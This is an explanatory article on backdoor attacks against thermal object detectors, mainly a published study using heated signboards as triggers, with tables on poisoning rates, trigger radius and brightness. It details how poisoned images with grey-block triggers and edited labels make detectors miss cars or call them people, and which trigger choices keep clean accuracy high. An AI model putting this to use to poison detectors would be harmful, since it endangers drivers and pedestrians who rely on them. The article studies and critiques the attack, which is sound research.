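# Heat and other physical-scene triggers for backdoors in object detectors, and which trigger properties matter

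## What is a backdoor in an object detector, and what does a thermal camera show it?

An object detector is a model that locates and labels the objects in an image. Self-driving cars, surveillance systems and traffic monitors depend on them. A backdoor in a detector is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The backdoored detector performs about as well as a normal one on ordinary images, but mislabels an object or misses it when the trigger is in view.

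Many triggers in the research literature are patterns that an experimenter draws into an image file. Others are physical things in the scene, such as a sticker, a particular T-shirt or, for a thermal camera, an object warmer or colder than its surroundings. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) placed an electrically heated signboard next to cars in a car park and trained a thermal detector that then missed those cars or reported them as people. They describe this as the first study of backdoors in thermal detectors, and it still appears to be the only published one that uses heat as the trigger.

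### What a detector reports

For each object it finds, a detector returns a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An image classifier gives one label to the whole picture. This difference matters for backdoors because a detector can get one object wrong and its neighbours right, and it can also report the same car twice with two different classes.

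Researchers measure how well a predicted box matches the true box with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. The score falls quickly as a box moves out of place. If a predicted box is the right size but sits a third of its width too far to the left, the shared area is two thirds of a box, the combined area is four thirds, and the IoU is only 0.5. An IoU of 0.5 is a common pass mark, and *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), the paper that first brought backdoors to object detection, used it throughout.

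Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual single-number measure of a detector's overall quality. It combines precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence cut-off tends to raise recall and lower precision, and plotting precision against recall over all cut-offs gives a curve. The area under that curve is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is the mAP. On thermal street images released by the camera maker FLIR, the unaltered detector of Yin and colleagues had an average precision of 82.5% for cars and 79.1% for people. These percentages are areas under curves rather than shares of objects found, so they aren't directly comparable with an attack success rate, which does count objects.

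Detectors come in two broad designs. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first picks out regions that may hold an object, then classifies each region. A one-stage detector such as those in the YOLO family predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Yin and colleagues attacked two YOLO versions and Faster R-CNN, and had somewhat less success against Faster R-CNN.

### Backdoors and adversarial patches

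In ordinary training, the model adjusts its weights until its outputs match the labels that people have given the training images. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds images that contain the trigger and have altered labels. The model then learns both a general rule for recognising cars and a narrow one for cars with the trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set. For example, 500 poisoned images in a training set of 10,000 give a rate of 5%. The survey also describes attacks in which the poisoned images keep plausible labels, which makes them harder to spot on inspection, but the heat-trigger attacks changed the labels.

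Like a backdoor trigger, an adversarial patch is an object in the scene that makes a detector fail, but it works on a model that nobody has tampered with, by exploiting weaknesses that normal training leaves behind. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a recent thermal example in *AdvDyn*. They built a panel of 24 small units whose infrared appearance changes under electrical control, computed its patterns against already trained detectors, and reported success rates of up to 91.55% in real wilderness and urban scenes.

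In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies patches and similar tricks as evasion, which requires control only over what the deployed model receives. A backdoor requires someone to influence training and someone to put the trigger in front of the camera later. This gives the attacker more freedom than a patch designer, who has to search for a pattern that causes errors in a given model. A backdoor trigger can be almost anything the camera can register, even a plain warm rectangle, because training teaches the model to link it to the error.

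It also changes what a careful user can notice. Testing a backdoored detector on held-out clean images will show little or nothing wrong, since its performance on clean images is exactly what the attacker has tried to preserve. (The line between the two families is not perfectly sharp. Abbasi and colleagues describe hybrid attacks that need a poisoned model and a specially computed disturbance of the input as well.)

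### Who could plant one

Three parties can plant a backdoor. A supplier of training data can alter images and labels, a contractor who trains the model for a customer can alter the training itself, and anyone who publishes a pretrained model can insert the backdoor before releasing it.

The data supplier carries out data poisoning in the strict sense, changing part of the data that the victim then trains on in the normal way. Chan and colleagues assume an attacker who releases a poisoned dataset on the internet and never touches the training process. The contractor and the model publisher have much more power, since they can change the training objective or the finished weights. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), a paper on backdoors in image models, calls these two kinds of attack "poisoning-based" and "model-supply". Chan and colleagues found that the backdoor in their detectors survived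 further training on clean data, so a user who downloads a pretrained model may not be able to remove a backdoor this way.

Researchers disagree about how much access an attacker needs. Yin and colleagues chose data poisoning because they argue that an attack that doesn't alter the model or the training procedure exposes a weakness in thermal detection itself, rather than in tampered training code. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) substantially raised the poisoning rate of earlier attacks on visible-light detectors and still found failures. They concluded that poisoned data alone does not plant strong and consistent backdoors. Their own method therefore assumes that the attacker controls training, which they defend as realistic because companies often outsource training. The disagreement may be partly due to measurement, since Dunnett and colleagues also counted how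 often the detector still reported the object's true class, which the success rate in the heat-trigger study does not include.

Supplying poisoned data appears to be a plausible way to attack large image collections gathered from the web. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from US and allied security agencies, describes datasets that are in effect lists of web addresses, some of which have lapsed. Whoever buys the lapsed domains controls what later users download from them. The guidance estimates that enough control for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many instances and $60 in some.

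Those prices should not be applied to thermal data, which is a different market. Li, Wu and Yang (2025) name the scarcity of large labelled thermal datasets as a main obstacle in the field in *A High-Performance Thermal Infrared Object Detection Framework with Centralized Regulation*. The two public sets in the heat-trigger study contain 13,460 and 7,521 images. I'd guess most people in the field would agree that a person could look through a set of that size, but that a developer with few alternatives has little choice about whom to trust.

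### The usual attack goals

A backdoor in a classifier usually has one aim, to push the image into a chosen class. A detector handles many objects in one image, so its backdoor has to link the trigger to particular objects. Chan and colleagues defined four ways to do this, and the terms for what a backdoored detector does wrong come from their work. They demonstrated the four ways on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 with ordinary colour photographs.

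| Goal | Effect of the trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object generation | The detector reports an object of a chosen class where there is none | A self-driving car brakes for a person who does not exist |
| Regional misclassification | The object at the trigger receives the chosen class | A security system takes a malicious car for an authorised person |
| Global misclassification | One trigger gives every object in the image the chosen class | A car on a motorway brakes because everything around it registers as a person |
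| Object disappearance | The detector no longer reports the object at the trigger | A car fails to register the pedestrian ahead |

*ODPure* (2026), a paper on cleaning triggered inputs, still defines misclassification, disappearance and generation attacks, and specifies that in a misclassification attack the box stays accurate while the label changes. Attacks on whole scenes have become more ambitious. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) cites one, Detector Collapse, in which a single backdoor causes all three effects across every object in view.

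Yin and colleagues tested misclassification (a car becomes a person) and disappearance (the car goes unreported), but not generation. Their object-affecting attack changes the result only for the object that carries the trigger, much like the regional goal in the table. In their range-affecting attack, one trigger changes the result for every car within a set distance in the image, which puts it between regional and global.

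### What a thermal camera records

A colour camera records the sunlight or lamplight that objects reflect. A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared radiation that all objects at everyday temperatures emit, so it works in total darkness. Yin and colleagues worked with wavelengths between 8 and 13 micrometres, more than ten times those of visible light; other authors extend the band to 14. Chen and colleagues list autonomous navigation, all-weather surveillance, search and rescue, and defence reconnaissance as current uses of thermal detection.

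Brightness in a thermal image stands for apparent temperature, which can differ a great deal from the temperature a thermometer would show. The reason is emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that gives how strongly a surface radiates compared with an ideal radiator at the same temperature. An opaque surface reflects what it does not absorb, so at a given wavelength the radiation leaving it towards the camera has two parts:

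radiation = ε × (ideal emission at the surface's temperature) + (1 − ε) × (radiation arriving from the surroundings)

where ε is the emissivity. Take two metal plates at 27 °C under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −23 °C. One plate has matt paint and an emissivity of 0.95; the other is bare and polished, with an emissivity of 0.1. A rough calculation with total radiation, ignoring the limits of the camera's band, gives the painted plate an apparent temperature of about 25 °C and the bare one about −17 °C. The polished plate is mostly showing the camera a reflection of the cold sky. The two plates are equally warm to the touch, and in the image one is bright and the other dark.

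The two ways to change how an object looks to a thermal camera are to heat or cool it and to change its surface. Yin and colleagues use a heated sign. Chen and colleagues use a panel whose emissivity changes while its actual temperature stays the same.

A thermal image also holds less information than a photograph. It has one grey channel instead of three and shows little surface texture. A printed pattern with strong colours may nearly vanish if the inks have similar emissivity and the sheet has a uniform temperature, so a trigger designed for a colour camera may not work on a thermal one. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) makes the same point about adversarial patches, which in the infrared must change an object's thermal appearance rather than its visible texture. For backdoors, Yin and colleagues reduce the designer's choices to the trigger's placement, material and temperature.

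An object's brightness in a thermal image can change while its temperature stays the same, which complicates every claim about temperature. Thermal cameras commonly record many more levels of brightness than the 256 of a standard grey image. Software compresses them to fit, often by spreading the 256 levels between the coldest and warmest parts of the current view. Suppose a parked car appears mid-grey and a bus with a hot engine drives into the frame. The engine is now the brightest part of the image, and the car turns darker. The size of this effect depends on the camera and its settings, and some cameras let the operator fix the scale.

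Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, compared infrared images from clear days, overcast days and clear dusks. The grey values of cars and people changed between conditions, but their brightness order stayed the same in most images. The paper cautions that weather and temperature do reverse some such orders. This suggests that a heat trigger's contrast with the car may carry over to a new scene better than any fixed shade of grey, though the study covered normal objects and did not test backdoors.

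### Digital tests, physical tests and the success rate

In a digital test, the experimenter draws the trigger into stored images. In a physical test, a camera records a real trigger in a real scene, so distance, viewing angle, weather and sensor noise also affect the image. Digital tests are cheap and let researchers vary one property while holding the rest fixed, but they cannot establish whether the drawn trigger resembles the real one closely enough. This is a known problem for visible-light detectors. Dunnett and colleagues cite earlier work on traffic signs in which models trained with synthetic triggers responded poorly to physical ones. The kind of trigger in the training images therefore matters, as well as the kind used in the test.

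For both kinds of test, Yin and colleagues measure the attack success rate in the same way. They run the backdoored detector on clean images and count the cars it gets right, meaning that it returns a box with the class "car" and sufficient IoU. Only those cars enter the calculation:

attack success rate = N(successful attacks) / N(objects correctly detected before the trigger was added)

A misclassification attack succeeds if the detector returns a box with sufficient IoU and the class "person". A disappearance attack succeeds if no box overlaps the car enough, so a box shifted mostly off the car also counts as a disappearance.

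The choice of denominator changes the attack's measured success rate. In an invented example, a set of test images contains 200 cars, and the backdoored detector finds 180 of them without the trigger. With the trigger present, it misses 171 of those 180, so the success rate is 171/180, or 95%. Dividing by all 200 cars would give 85.5%, which understates the attack's success by including 20 cars that the detector missed even without the trigger. Counting every missed car in the triggered images would overstate it by attributing those 20 misses to the trigger.

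The choice is sensible, but it leaves out of the denominator any cars that the detector misses because of the poisoning. Suppose a clumsier backdoor damaged the detector so badly that it found only 120 of the 200 cars on clean images, and the trigger then hid 114 of them. The success rate would again be 95%, even though any buyer would reject the detector for missing so many cars on clean images.

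For that reason, the success rate should be read alongside the clean-accuracy change, which Yin and colleagues call Benign Accuracy Fluctuation. This is the backdoored model's mAP on clean images minus the clean model's, in percentage points. They report it separately for people and cars. In one of their digital settings, the clean model scored 82.5% on cars and the backdoored model scored 79.1%, a change of −3.4 points. A value near zero means the backdoor would be hard to notice from ordinary test scores.

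Neither number rules out the simpler explanation that a car was missed because the trigger object covers part of it or confuses any detector, backdoored or not. Showing the same object to an unaltered detector would test this. Testing the trigger at a temperature that should not activate the backdoor can also help, and Yin and colleagues ran tests of this kind.

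## How is a heat-triggered backdoor planted?

In both attacks, Yin and colleagues draw triggers into some of the training images and edit the labels of certain cars. In the object-affecting attack, every car in a poisoned image has its own trigger. In the range-affecting attack, the image has a single trigger, and the label edits apply to all cars near it.

### A grey block on every car

A heated sign with an even temperature appears in a thermal image as a patch of even grey, so a plain block of one pixel value can stand in for it in digital tests. For a car o whose bounding box has size s, the altered car is

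o′ = o + y(p, λs)

where y is a block of brightness p, and λ sets how much of the box it fills. The plus sign stands for pasting the block over the car. Because the block scales with the box, it shrinks on distant cars as a real sign would. Most of the experiments use a brightness of 192 on the scale from 0 to 255, somewhat warmer than mid-grey.

The attacker then either changes the car's label to "person", leaving its box in place, or deletes the label altogether.

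### What the label change does during training

Training works by reducing the network's loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. For YOLOv5, the detector in most of the experiments, the loss has three parts:

L = α·L_cls + β·L_conf + γ·L_box

L_cls penalises a wrong class, L_conf penalises wrong confidence that an object is present, and L_box penalises a badly placed box. The constants α, β and γ weight these terms. The class and box terms apply only where a label marks an object.

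Changing the label from "car" to "person" affects L_cls. According to documentation from Ultralytics, YOLOv5's developer, this part of the loss is a binary cross-entropy, which treats each class separately. It adds −log(score) for the labelled class and −log(1 − score) for every other class. Suppose the network gives a car with a block on it a score of 0.9 for "car" and 0.05 for "person". These two scores add about 0.16 to the loss with the true label and about 5.3 with the false one. Classifying every car as a person would reduce the loss on cars with the block but raise it on the clean cars, which are the majority. Raising the "person" score only when the block is present reduces the loss on the cars with the block without raising it on the clean ones.

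Deleting the label changes L_conf because the patch of image that the car occupies now counts as empty, like road or sky. In a simplified version of the loss, a confidence of 0.9 at that spot adds about 0.1 with the label and about 2.3 without it.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* supports this division for other detectors, as it also places misclassification backdoors in the classification branch. Dunnett and colleagues point out that misclassification and disappearance attacks are closely related, since most detectors treat "no object" much like another class. On that view, a disappearance attack is a misclassification attack whose target class is the background.

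Relabelling and deletion also affected accuracy on clean images differently. With 20% of the images poisoned, relabelling succeeded on 97.87% of cars and lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points for people and 3.4 for cars. Deletion succeeded on 98.54% of cars and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points for people and 5.0 for cars. This is probably because the relabelling model mislabels some ordinary cars as people, which adds false alarms to the person class, while the deletion model misses some ordinary cars.

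### How much poisoned data it takes

Yin and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for the object-affecting attack, which aimed to make a YOLOv5 detector label cars as people. They used the thermal half of FLIR's second public dataset, which has 13,460 street images of 640 × 512 pixels.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Clean-accuracy change, people | Clean-accuracy change, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
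| 1% | 52.83% | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2% | 85.33% | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| 5% | 92.50% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 10% | 97.30% | −4.8 | −2.6 |
| 15% | 97.63% | −6.1 | −3.3 |
| 20% | 97.87% | −5.6 | −3.4 |

Even 1% of the images, at most about 135, was enough to change the result for half the cars. Most of the gain comes between 1% and 2%, and Yin and colleagues conclude that an attacker should stay above 2%. From 10% upwards the success rate barely moves. The clean-accuracy loss on people jumps from under one point at 5% to nearly five at 10%, so the default rate of 20% buys very little for what it costs in stealth. (Each row gives one figure without a spread over repeated training runs, and differences of a few tenths of a point shouldn't carry any weight.)

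These rates look surprisingly good compared with the results of Dunnett and colleagues, who found that raising the poisoning rate of older visible-light disappearance attacks improved the attacks little and reduced clean accuracy. Differences in how each group tested its attacks may explain part of the gap.

Dunnett and colleagues put the trigger on one object at a time, with a fresh copy of the image for each, whereas Yin and colleagues added triggers to the cars in a test image together, as in training. A model could pass Yin and colleagues' test by learning an image-wide rule, "if there is a block anywhere, label cars as people", rather than a rule about each car. The digital success rate does not distinguish between these rules. The name "object-affecting" therefore describes how the attacker changed the labels, and the digital figures do not establish that an untouched car beside a triggered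 one keeps its correct label.

### One trigger for a whole neighbourhood

The range-affecting attack does have a boundary built into its labels. The attacker places one trigger in the image, either a thin vertical strip that imitates a telephone pole or a block that imitates a street sign. If the trigger's centre is at (a, b) and a car's centre is at (a_o, b_o), the label changes when

√((a_o − a)² + (b_o − b)²) ≤ r

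where r is a radius in pixels. A car whose centre is 149 pixels away becomes a "person" at a radius of 150, and one at 151 pixels stays a car. The radius is a distance in the picture. Two cars at equal pixel distances from the trigger can be a few metres from it or a long way down the road.

Yin and colleagues trained YOLOv5 with six trigger radii, again using the FLIR images and poisoning 20% of them. The trigger's centre was always at (160, 206), left of the middle of the frame. The second column below is calculated geometrically from that position.

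| Radius (pixels) | Share of the image inside the circle | Attack success rate | Clean-accuracy change, people | Clean-accuracy change, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 77.45% | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| 100 | 10% | 94.15% | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 150 | 22% | 96.55% | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| 200 | 36% | 96.38% | −6.9 | −3.4 |
| 250 | 50% | 96.50% | −19.5 | −8.4 |
| 300 | 63% | 98.19% | −31.8 | −16.4 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the low success rate at 50 pixels to a lack of training examples, since few cars fall inside so small a circle. The success rate at 300 pixels, 98.19%, is the highest in the table, but the detector that produced it is close to useless. Its clean accuracy on people fell 31.8 points, from 79.1% to about 47%. The success rate counts only cars that the damaged detector still recognises on clean images, so it doesn't reflect this loss. From 250 pixels on, clean accuracy drops sharply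 but the success rates don't fall, although Yin and colleagues write that the attack weakens there.

A plausible cause of that collapse is that the trigger is too far from many of the relabeled cars to leave much trace in the features the network uses to classify them. The training data then contains many cars labeled "person" with little to set them apart from ordinary cars, so the model starts to report ordinary cars as people. This is an inference from the figures, but it would also explain why people lose about twice as many points as cars. The number of false labels can't be the cause, because the object-affecting attack at the same poisoning rate relabels every car in the poisoned images, and people lose only 5.6 points. With a circle of 300 pixels, fewer cars are relabeled, but people lose nearly six times as many points.

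The sharp edge of the circle causes a milder version of the same difficulty. Yin and colleagues found that the attack weakens as cars approach the boundary, so when they compared detectors, they trained with a radius of 150 and tested with a radius of 120. This leaves out the outer 36% of the circle's area. For YOLOv5, the smaller test radius seems to make a difference of only about one percentage point (97.44% in that comparison, 96.55% in the sweep above).

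Cars outside the circle mostly kept their labels. In a related experiment, the circle's radius varied from 80 to 160 pixels depending on the trigger's brightness, and the detector labeled between 4% and 9% of the cars outside it as people. The network had evidently learned something about where the affected cars were.

### Do shared grid cells explain the range?

Yin and colleagues attribute the range effect to how a one-stage detector divides an image. YOLO models lay grids over the image, and each cell predicts objects. On their account, every cell that a car overlaps helps detect it. A trigger beside the car can share some of those cells, so training can link the trigger to the car even though it lies outside the car's box.

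That description doesn't quite match how these detectors train. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Neural Network* (2024) describes the closely related YOLOv4, in which only the cell at the centre of an object's box is trained to predict the object, and the target for other cells is zero. YOLOv5 can assign one box to more than one cell because, as Ultralytics explains, a predicted centre may lie up to half a cell outside the cell that predicts it. This adds only cells next to the centre cell, so a cell at the car's bumper usually isn't trained to detect the car.

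The distances are a bigger problem. *A lightweight and accurate YOLO-like network for small target detection* (Betti, 2022) lists the spacing of YOLOv3's three grids as 8, 16 and 32 pixels, and YOLOv5 reuses YOLOv3's output stage. A car whose centre is 150 pixels from the trigger is nearly five cells away on the coarsest grid and nearly nineteen on the finest. A car close to the camera may be wide enough to span that distance, but a distant car 40 pixels wide is not, and its label still changed.

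The network's receptive field can cover these distances. This is the area of the input image that can influence a single output. A detector passes the image through many layers of small filters, and each layer widens the area by

(filter width − 1) × (spacing of the grid the filter works on)

so a filter three cells wide on an 8-pixel grid adds 16 pixels. Summed over the whole of YOLOv3, Betti's calculation gives fields 213, 533 and 917 pixels wide for the fine, middle and coarse grids. Half of each width is the furthest a trigger can be, horizontally or vertically, and still affect a cell's output: about 106, 266 and 458 pixels. The figure for the fine grid is probably too low, because that grid also receives features passed back from the coarser ones.

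YOLOv5's feature extractor follows a design called CSPDarknet53. Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao (2020) report in *YOLOv4* that its receptive field is 725 pixels wide. They chose the design partly for that width, since a receptive field larger than an object also covers the object's surroundings. Surroundings normally help a detector identify an object, because a blurred warm shape is more likely to be a car on a road than on a roof. The range-affecting attack may simply exploit this use of context, with the detector using the pole or sign as it would any other scenery to decide what the object is.

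This explanation is also an inference, because no experiment in the heat study isolates the receptive field, but it fits more of the results. It allows for success at 150 pixels, and it predicts a gradual weakening, since pixels near the edge of a receptive field reach the output along fewer paths and usually affect it less. It would also suggest trouble at long distances, where clean accuracy did collapse. Shared cells may still help when the trigger is right beside a large car.

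### The trigger that never moved

Because the trigger is fixed at (160, 206), the sweep cannot distinguish between two rules the network might have learned: "cars within 150 pixels of the trigger are people" and "when the trigger is present, cars in the left-centre part of the frame are people". Moving the trigger at test time would tell them apart, but Yin and colleagues report no such test for the range-affecting attack.

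Results from visible-light detectors suggest that the difference could be large. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) kept a patch in one place during training and then moved it. They tested DETR, a detector built on a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. A standard backdoor meant to make DETR label every object a person succeeded on 85.23% of objects with the patch in its usual place, but on an average of 4.45% across positions over the whole image. In a smaller experiment, alternating between two positions in training raised the average from 5.9% to between 17% and 47%, depending on the pair, but the backdoor still worked less well farther from the trained positions.

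DETR is built differently from YOLO, and the patch was a pattern in ordinary colour photographs, so these figures don't transfer directly. Ordinary YOLOv5 training also partly guards against learning a rule tied to one place in the frame. Ultralytics lists several random changes to the training images, including flipping, shifting, rescaling and "mosaic", which combines four images into one. All of these move the trigger and the cars together. If Yin and colleagues kept them on, the distance between trigger and car would be a more reliable cue than position in the frame. However, rescaling would also change the radius, and a mosaic could place correctly labelled cars from a clean image next to the trigger. The sweep supports a claim about one trigger position, and we don't know how far the result extends to others.

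### Three detectors, two datasets

Yin and colleagues repeated both attacks on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and on a second dataset, FIR_Det, which consists of the 7,521 far-infrared images (640 × 480 pixels) in a University of Tokyo team's driving dataset. They again aimed to make the detectors label cars as people. They poisoned 20% of the images in every case except the object-affecting attack on FIR_Det, where they poisoned 10%.

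| Detector | Object-affecting, FLIR | Range-affecting, FLIR | Object-affecting, FIR_Det | Range-affecting, FIR_Det |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 97.46% | 97.44% | 97.32% | 96.69% |
| YOLOv3 | 96.36% | 97.45% | 96.65% | 98.04% |
| Faster R-CNN | 90.01% | 84.30% | 92.21% | 81.61% |

Clean accuracy fell only slightly. The largest loss was 2.9 points, for detecting people with YOLOv5 on the FLIR images, and Faster R-CNN never lost a full point in either class.

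Faster R-CNN resisted both attacks somewhat better. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the varied sizes of its candidate boxes (the regions it picks out in its first stage), which may disturb how the detector extracts the trigger's features. The table makes this explanation fairly convincing. Moving the trigger from on the car to near it made almost no difference for the YOLO models, but it weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN by about 6 points on FLIR and 11 on FIR_Det, as one would expect of a detector whose final decision rests on features from inside a candidate box.

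The same figures count against shared grid cells as the main explanation for the range effect. Faster R-CNN does not assign a car's final class to a grid cell, but a trigger outside the car still changed the result for more than 80% of cars. Features inside a candidate box contain some information from outside it, because the layers that compute them have receptive fields that extend beyond the box.

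Part of the gap may arise because the clean Faster R-CNN was a much weaker detector to begin with. Its average precision for people on the FLIR images was only 51.65%, against 79.1% for YOLOv5, and a misclassification attack succeeds only if the detector produces a confident "person". This can't explain the whole gap, because on FIR_Det the clean Faster R-CNN scored far higher for people, at 79.59%, yet the range-affecting attack did slightly worse.

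The rates for Faster R-CNN may also overstate the attack's success, because they would include any car that the detector reports as both a person and a car. Dunnett and colleagues checked for such double reports on photographs of traffic signs, using the misclassification attack of Chan and colleagues, which also relies only on poisoned data. With the trigger at fixed positions on the signs, the attack succeeded at rates of 96.57% for YOLOv5 and 95.74% for Faster R-CNN. The true detection rates, the share of triggered objects still reported under their correct class, were 3.14% and 85.74%. YOLOv5 had replaced the correct label, while Faster R-CNN had mostly added a second one. If thermal detectors behave the same way, the YOLO results above do reflect replaced labels, but many of the cars in the bottom row were still detected as cars too.

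The comparison also covers only misclassification, and disappearance might depend even more on the detector. Dunnett and colleagues tested an attack that deletes the labels of triggered objects, as the heat-trigger attack does. On the traffic signs, it hid 65.05% of objects from YOLOv5 and 4.21% from Faster R-CNN.

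## Does the trigger's temperature matter?

Yin and colleagues' digital tests support a narrower claim about temperature than their abstract, which describes it as an especially strong influence on how well a heat trigger works. A detector can learn a trigger of almost any brightness, and the attacker's choice of brightness hardly changes the success rate. It mainly affects how much the backdoor damages ordinary detection. Temperature matters more after training, because a trigger much warmer or colder than the ones in the training images may fail to activate the backdoor. An attacker can also exploit this by using temperature as a switch.

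### From degrees to shades of grey

The images in a digital test contain no temperatures, only pixel values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). To connect the two, Yin and colleagues measured the temperatures that corresponded to different pixel values in several thermal images. They then fitted a straight line to pixel value against the fourth power of temperature, which gave

p = 1.4221 × 10⁻⁴ × T⁴ − 15.4760

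where p is the pixel value and T the temperature. At 31.7 °C, for example, T⁴ is about 1,009,800. Multiplying by the first constant gives 143.6, and subtracting the second leaves 128, the middle of the scale. The curve starts at black at 18.2 °C and reaches white just above 37.1 °C. The two sign temperatures in the field tests, 26.6 °C and 36.8 °C, come out at about 56 and 245.

Because of the fourth power, equal steps in brightness correspond to very unequal steps in temperature. The table divides the brightness scale into four equal bands and gives the formula's temperature range for each (widths calculated before rounding).

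| Brightness band | Temperature range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 18.2–27.3 °C | 9.2 °C |
| 64–127 | 27.3–31.7 °C | 4.4 °C |
| 128–191 | 31.7–34.8 °C | 3.1 °C |
| 192–255 | 34.8–37.1 °C | 2.4 °C |

One degree of warming brightens a surface by about 3 levels at the cold end and about 29 at the hot end. A gust of wind might cool a sign at 36.8 °C by roughly 2 °C, which would be enough to drop it out of the top band. A sign at 20 °C could warm or cool by the same amount with little visible effect. Chen and colleagues say that infrared adversarial patches that rely on heating and cooling suffer from uncontrollable thermal drift and from blurring of the sharp edges they need. Blurring should matter less for a plain warm rectangle, but drift affects any heated object.

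### A calibration, not a law of radiation

The formula gives sensible values only if T is in degrees Celsius. With T in kelvin, a sign at 27 °C (300 K) would get a pixel value of more than a million, and only signs between 18 and 37 K, which is colder than −235 °C, would get values between 0 and 255.

The temperature scale matters because the fourth power makes the formula look like the Stefan–Boltzmann law, under which the total radiation from an ideal surface rises with the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. Celsius temperatures are counted from the melting point of ice instead, so raising them to the fourth power has no physical meaning. Taken literally, the formula gives a surface at −25 °C the same brightness as one at 25 °C, since the minus sign disappears.

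The real law would also produce a much straighter curve. Between 18.2 °C and 37.1 °C, total radiation rises by only about 29%. If a camera spread that rise evenly over its grey levels, a surface would reach the middle of the scale at about 28 °C, not the formula's 31.7 °C. The strong bend in the fitted curve probably comes from the camera's image processing or from combining measurements from images with different brightness scales.

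*Thermal Chameleon* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) converts raw sensor values to temperatures with a formula derived from Planck's law, which describes how much an ideal surface radiates at each wavelength. The formula calculates the temperature in kelvin, subtracts 273.15 to convert it to Celsius, and includes offset and calibration constants specific to each camera. *Simultaneous temperature estimation and nonuniformity correction from multiple frames* (2023) explains that every camera needs its own calibration data because of small manufacturing differences, and that the classical method repeats the calibration at several surrounding temperatures.

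The heat-trigger formula estimates temperature from a finished grey image, which is even less reliable. FLIR, the camera maker, says in *Can I convert 8-bit AGC’d data to temperature in manual AGC mode?* that it does not test or specify such conversions. The formula is best read as a calibration for one camera under the conditions in which Yin and colleagues measured.

The formula does not fit the street images in the digital tests. Lee and colleagues calculated that the training scenes in the same FLIR dataset have an average temperature of 18 °C, with a standard deviation of about 14 °C. Under the formula, any point at or below that average would be completely black. A grey block with a value of 192 in one of those images therefore does not simulate a sign at 34.8 °C. The digital tests vary the trigger's brightness, and any statement about degrees depends on a further assumption about the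 camera.

### The same sign on a hotter day

Thermal cameras usually adjust their brightness scale to the current view. Das, Matthies and Daftry (2020), in *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras*, model this adjustment as

brightness = (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

where I is the sensor's response at one point, and I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest responses in the same frame. The result runs from 0 to 1, and multiplying it by 255 gives a pixel value.

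Yin and colleagues found that nearly all the images in their two datasets contain both a pixel at 0 and a pixel at 255. They concluded that each image's scale runs from the coldest to the warmest temperature in its scene. A fixed formula cannot describe a scale that changes from image to image.

Assume for simplicity that the sensor's response rises linearly with temperature. On a mild day, the coldest point in view is 18.2 °C and the warmest is 37.1 °C, so a sign at 36.8 °C has a pixel value of about 251, which is almost white. On a hot afternoon, the shaded wall behind the cars is 28 °C and a sunlit bonnet is 60 °C. The same sign, still at 36.8 °C, now has a pixel value of 70 and appears dark grey. It has dropped from the top band to the second lowest, and would have to reach nearly 60 °C to look almost white again.

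A dark trigger may survive the change more easily. An unheated sign in the shade would still be among the coldest things in view, although its temperature had risen with everything else. (An electric heater can't hold a sign at 26.6 °C when the air is warmer than that.)

On a cold night the sign may be the warmest object in view, and heating it further then darkens the cars in the image instead of changing the sign. If the coldest point is at 5 °C and a parked car is at 12 °C, the sign is white at both 25 °C and 45 °C, but the car's pixel value falls from about 89 to about 45. A heated sign can be mid-grey only if something hotter is also in the frame.

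These examples use the simplest kind of rescaling. According to Lee and colleagues, other methods ignore the most extreme 1% of pixels at each end, or redistribute the grey levels according to how many pixels share each temperature. The software that compresses raw values to 256 levels is called automatic gain control. Users can slow its reaction to a new object, according to *Why does a thermal image suddenly turn bright or dark*, by the camera's maker, FLIR. Turning off the gain control and fixing the temperature range by hand removes the problem, but Das and colleagues point out that this requires prior knowledge of the environment.

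The choice of conversion method has a large effect even on detectors without a backdoor. Lee and colleagues trained YOLOX, another one-stage detector, on FLIR's street images converted in different ways. At an IoU of 0.5, its mAP was 81.6% with rescaling between the minimum and maximum, and 64.9% with a method that evens out the distribution of grey levels. A backdoor that depends on a particular shade of grey might be more sensitive still, but Yin and colleagues do not appear to have tested theirs under more than one conversion. Teledyne FLIR lists 16-bit frames, recorded before gain control, as part of the dataset, so the data for such a test exist.

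### What a change in brightness costs

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of brightness by training YOLOv5 detectors with object-affecting triggers of different pixel values, keeping the trigger's size and position fixed. The triggers were meant to make the detectors report cars as people. Success rates ranged only from 97.09% to 98.21% across all the values tested, from black to white, a difference too small to rank them.

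The loss of normal performance varied far more. Clean accuracy on people fell by 0.1 points with a black trigger (value 0), by 5.6 points at the default value of 192, and by 10.4 points at 128, where the detector's average precision for people dropped from 79.1% to 68.7%. A buyer who tested the detector on ordinary images would have a good chance of noticing that last drop, but would not notice the one from the black trigger.

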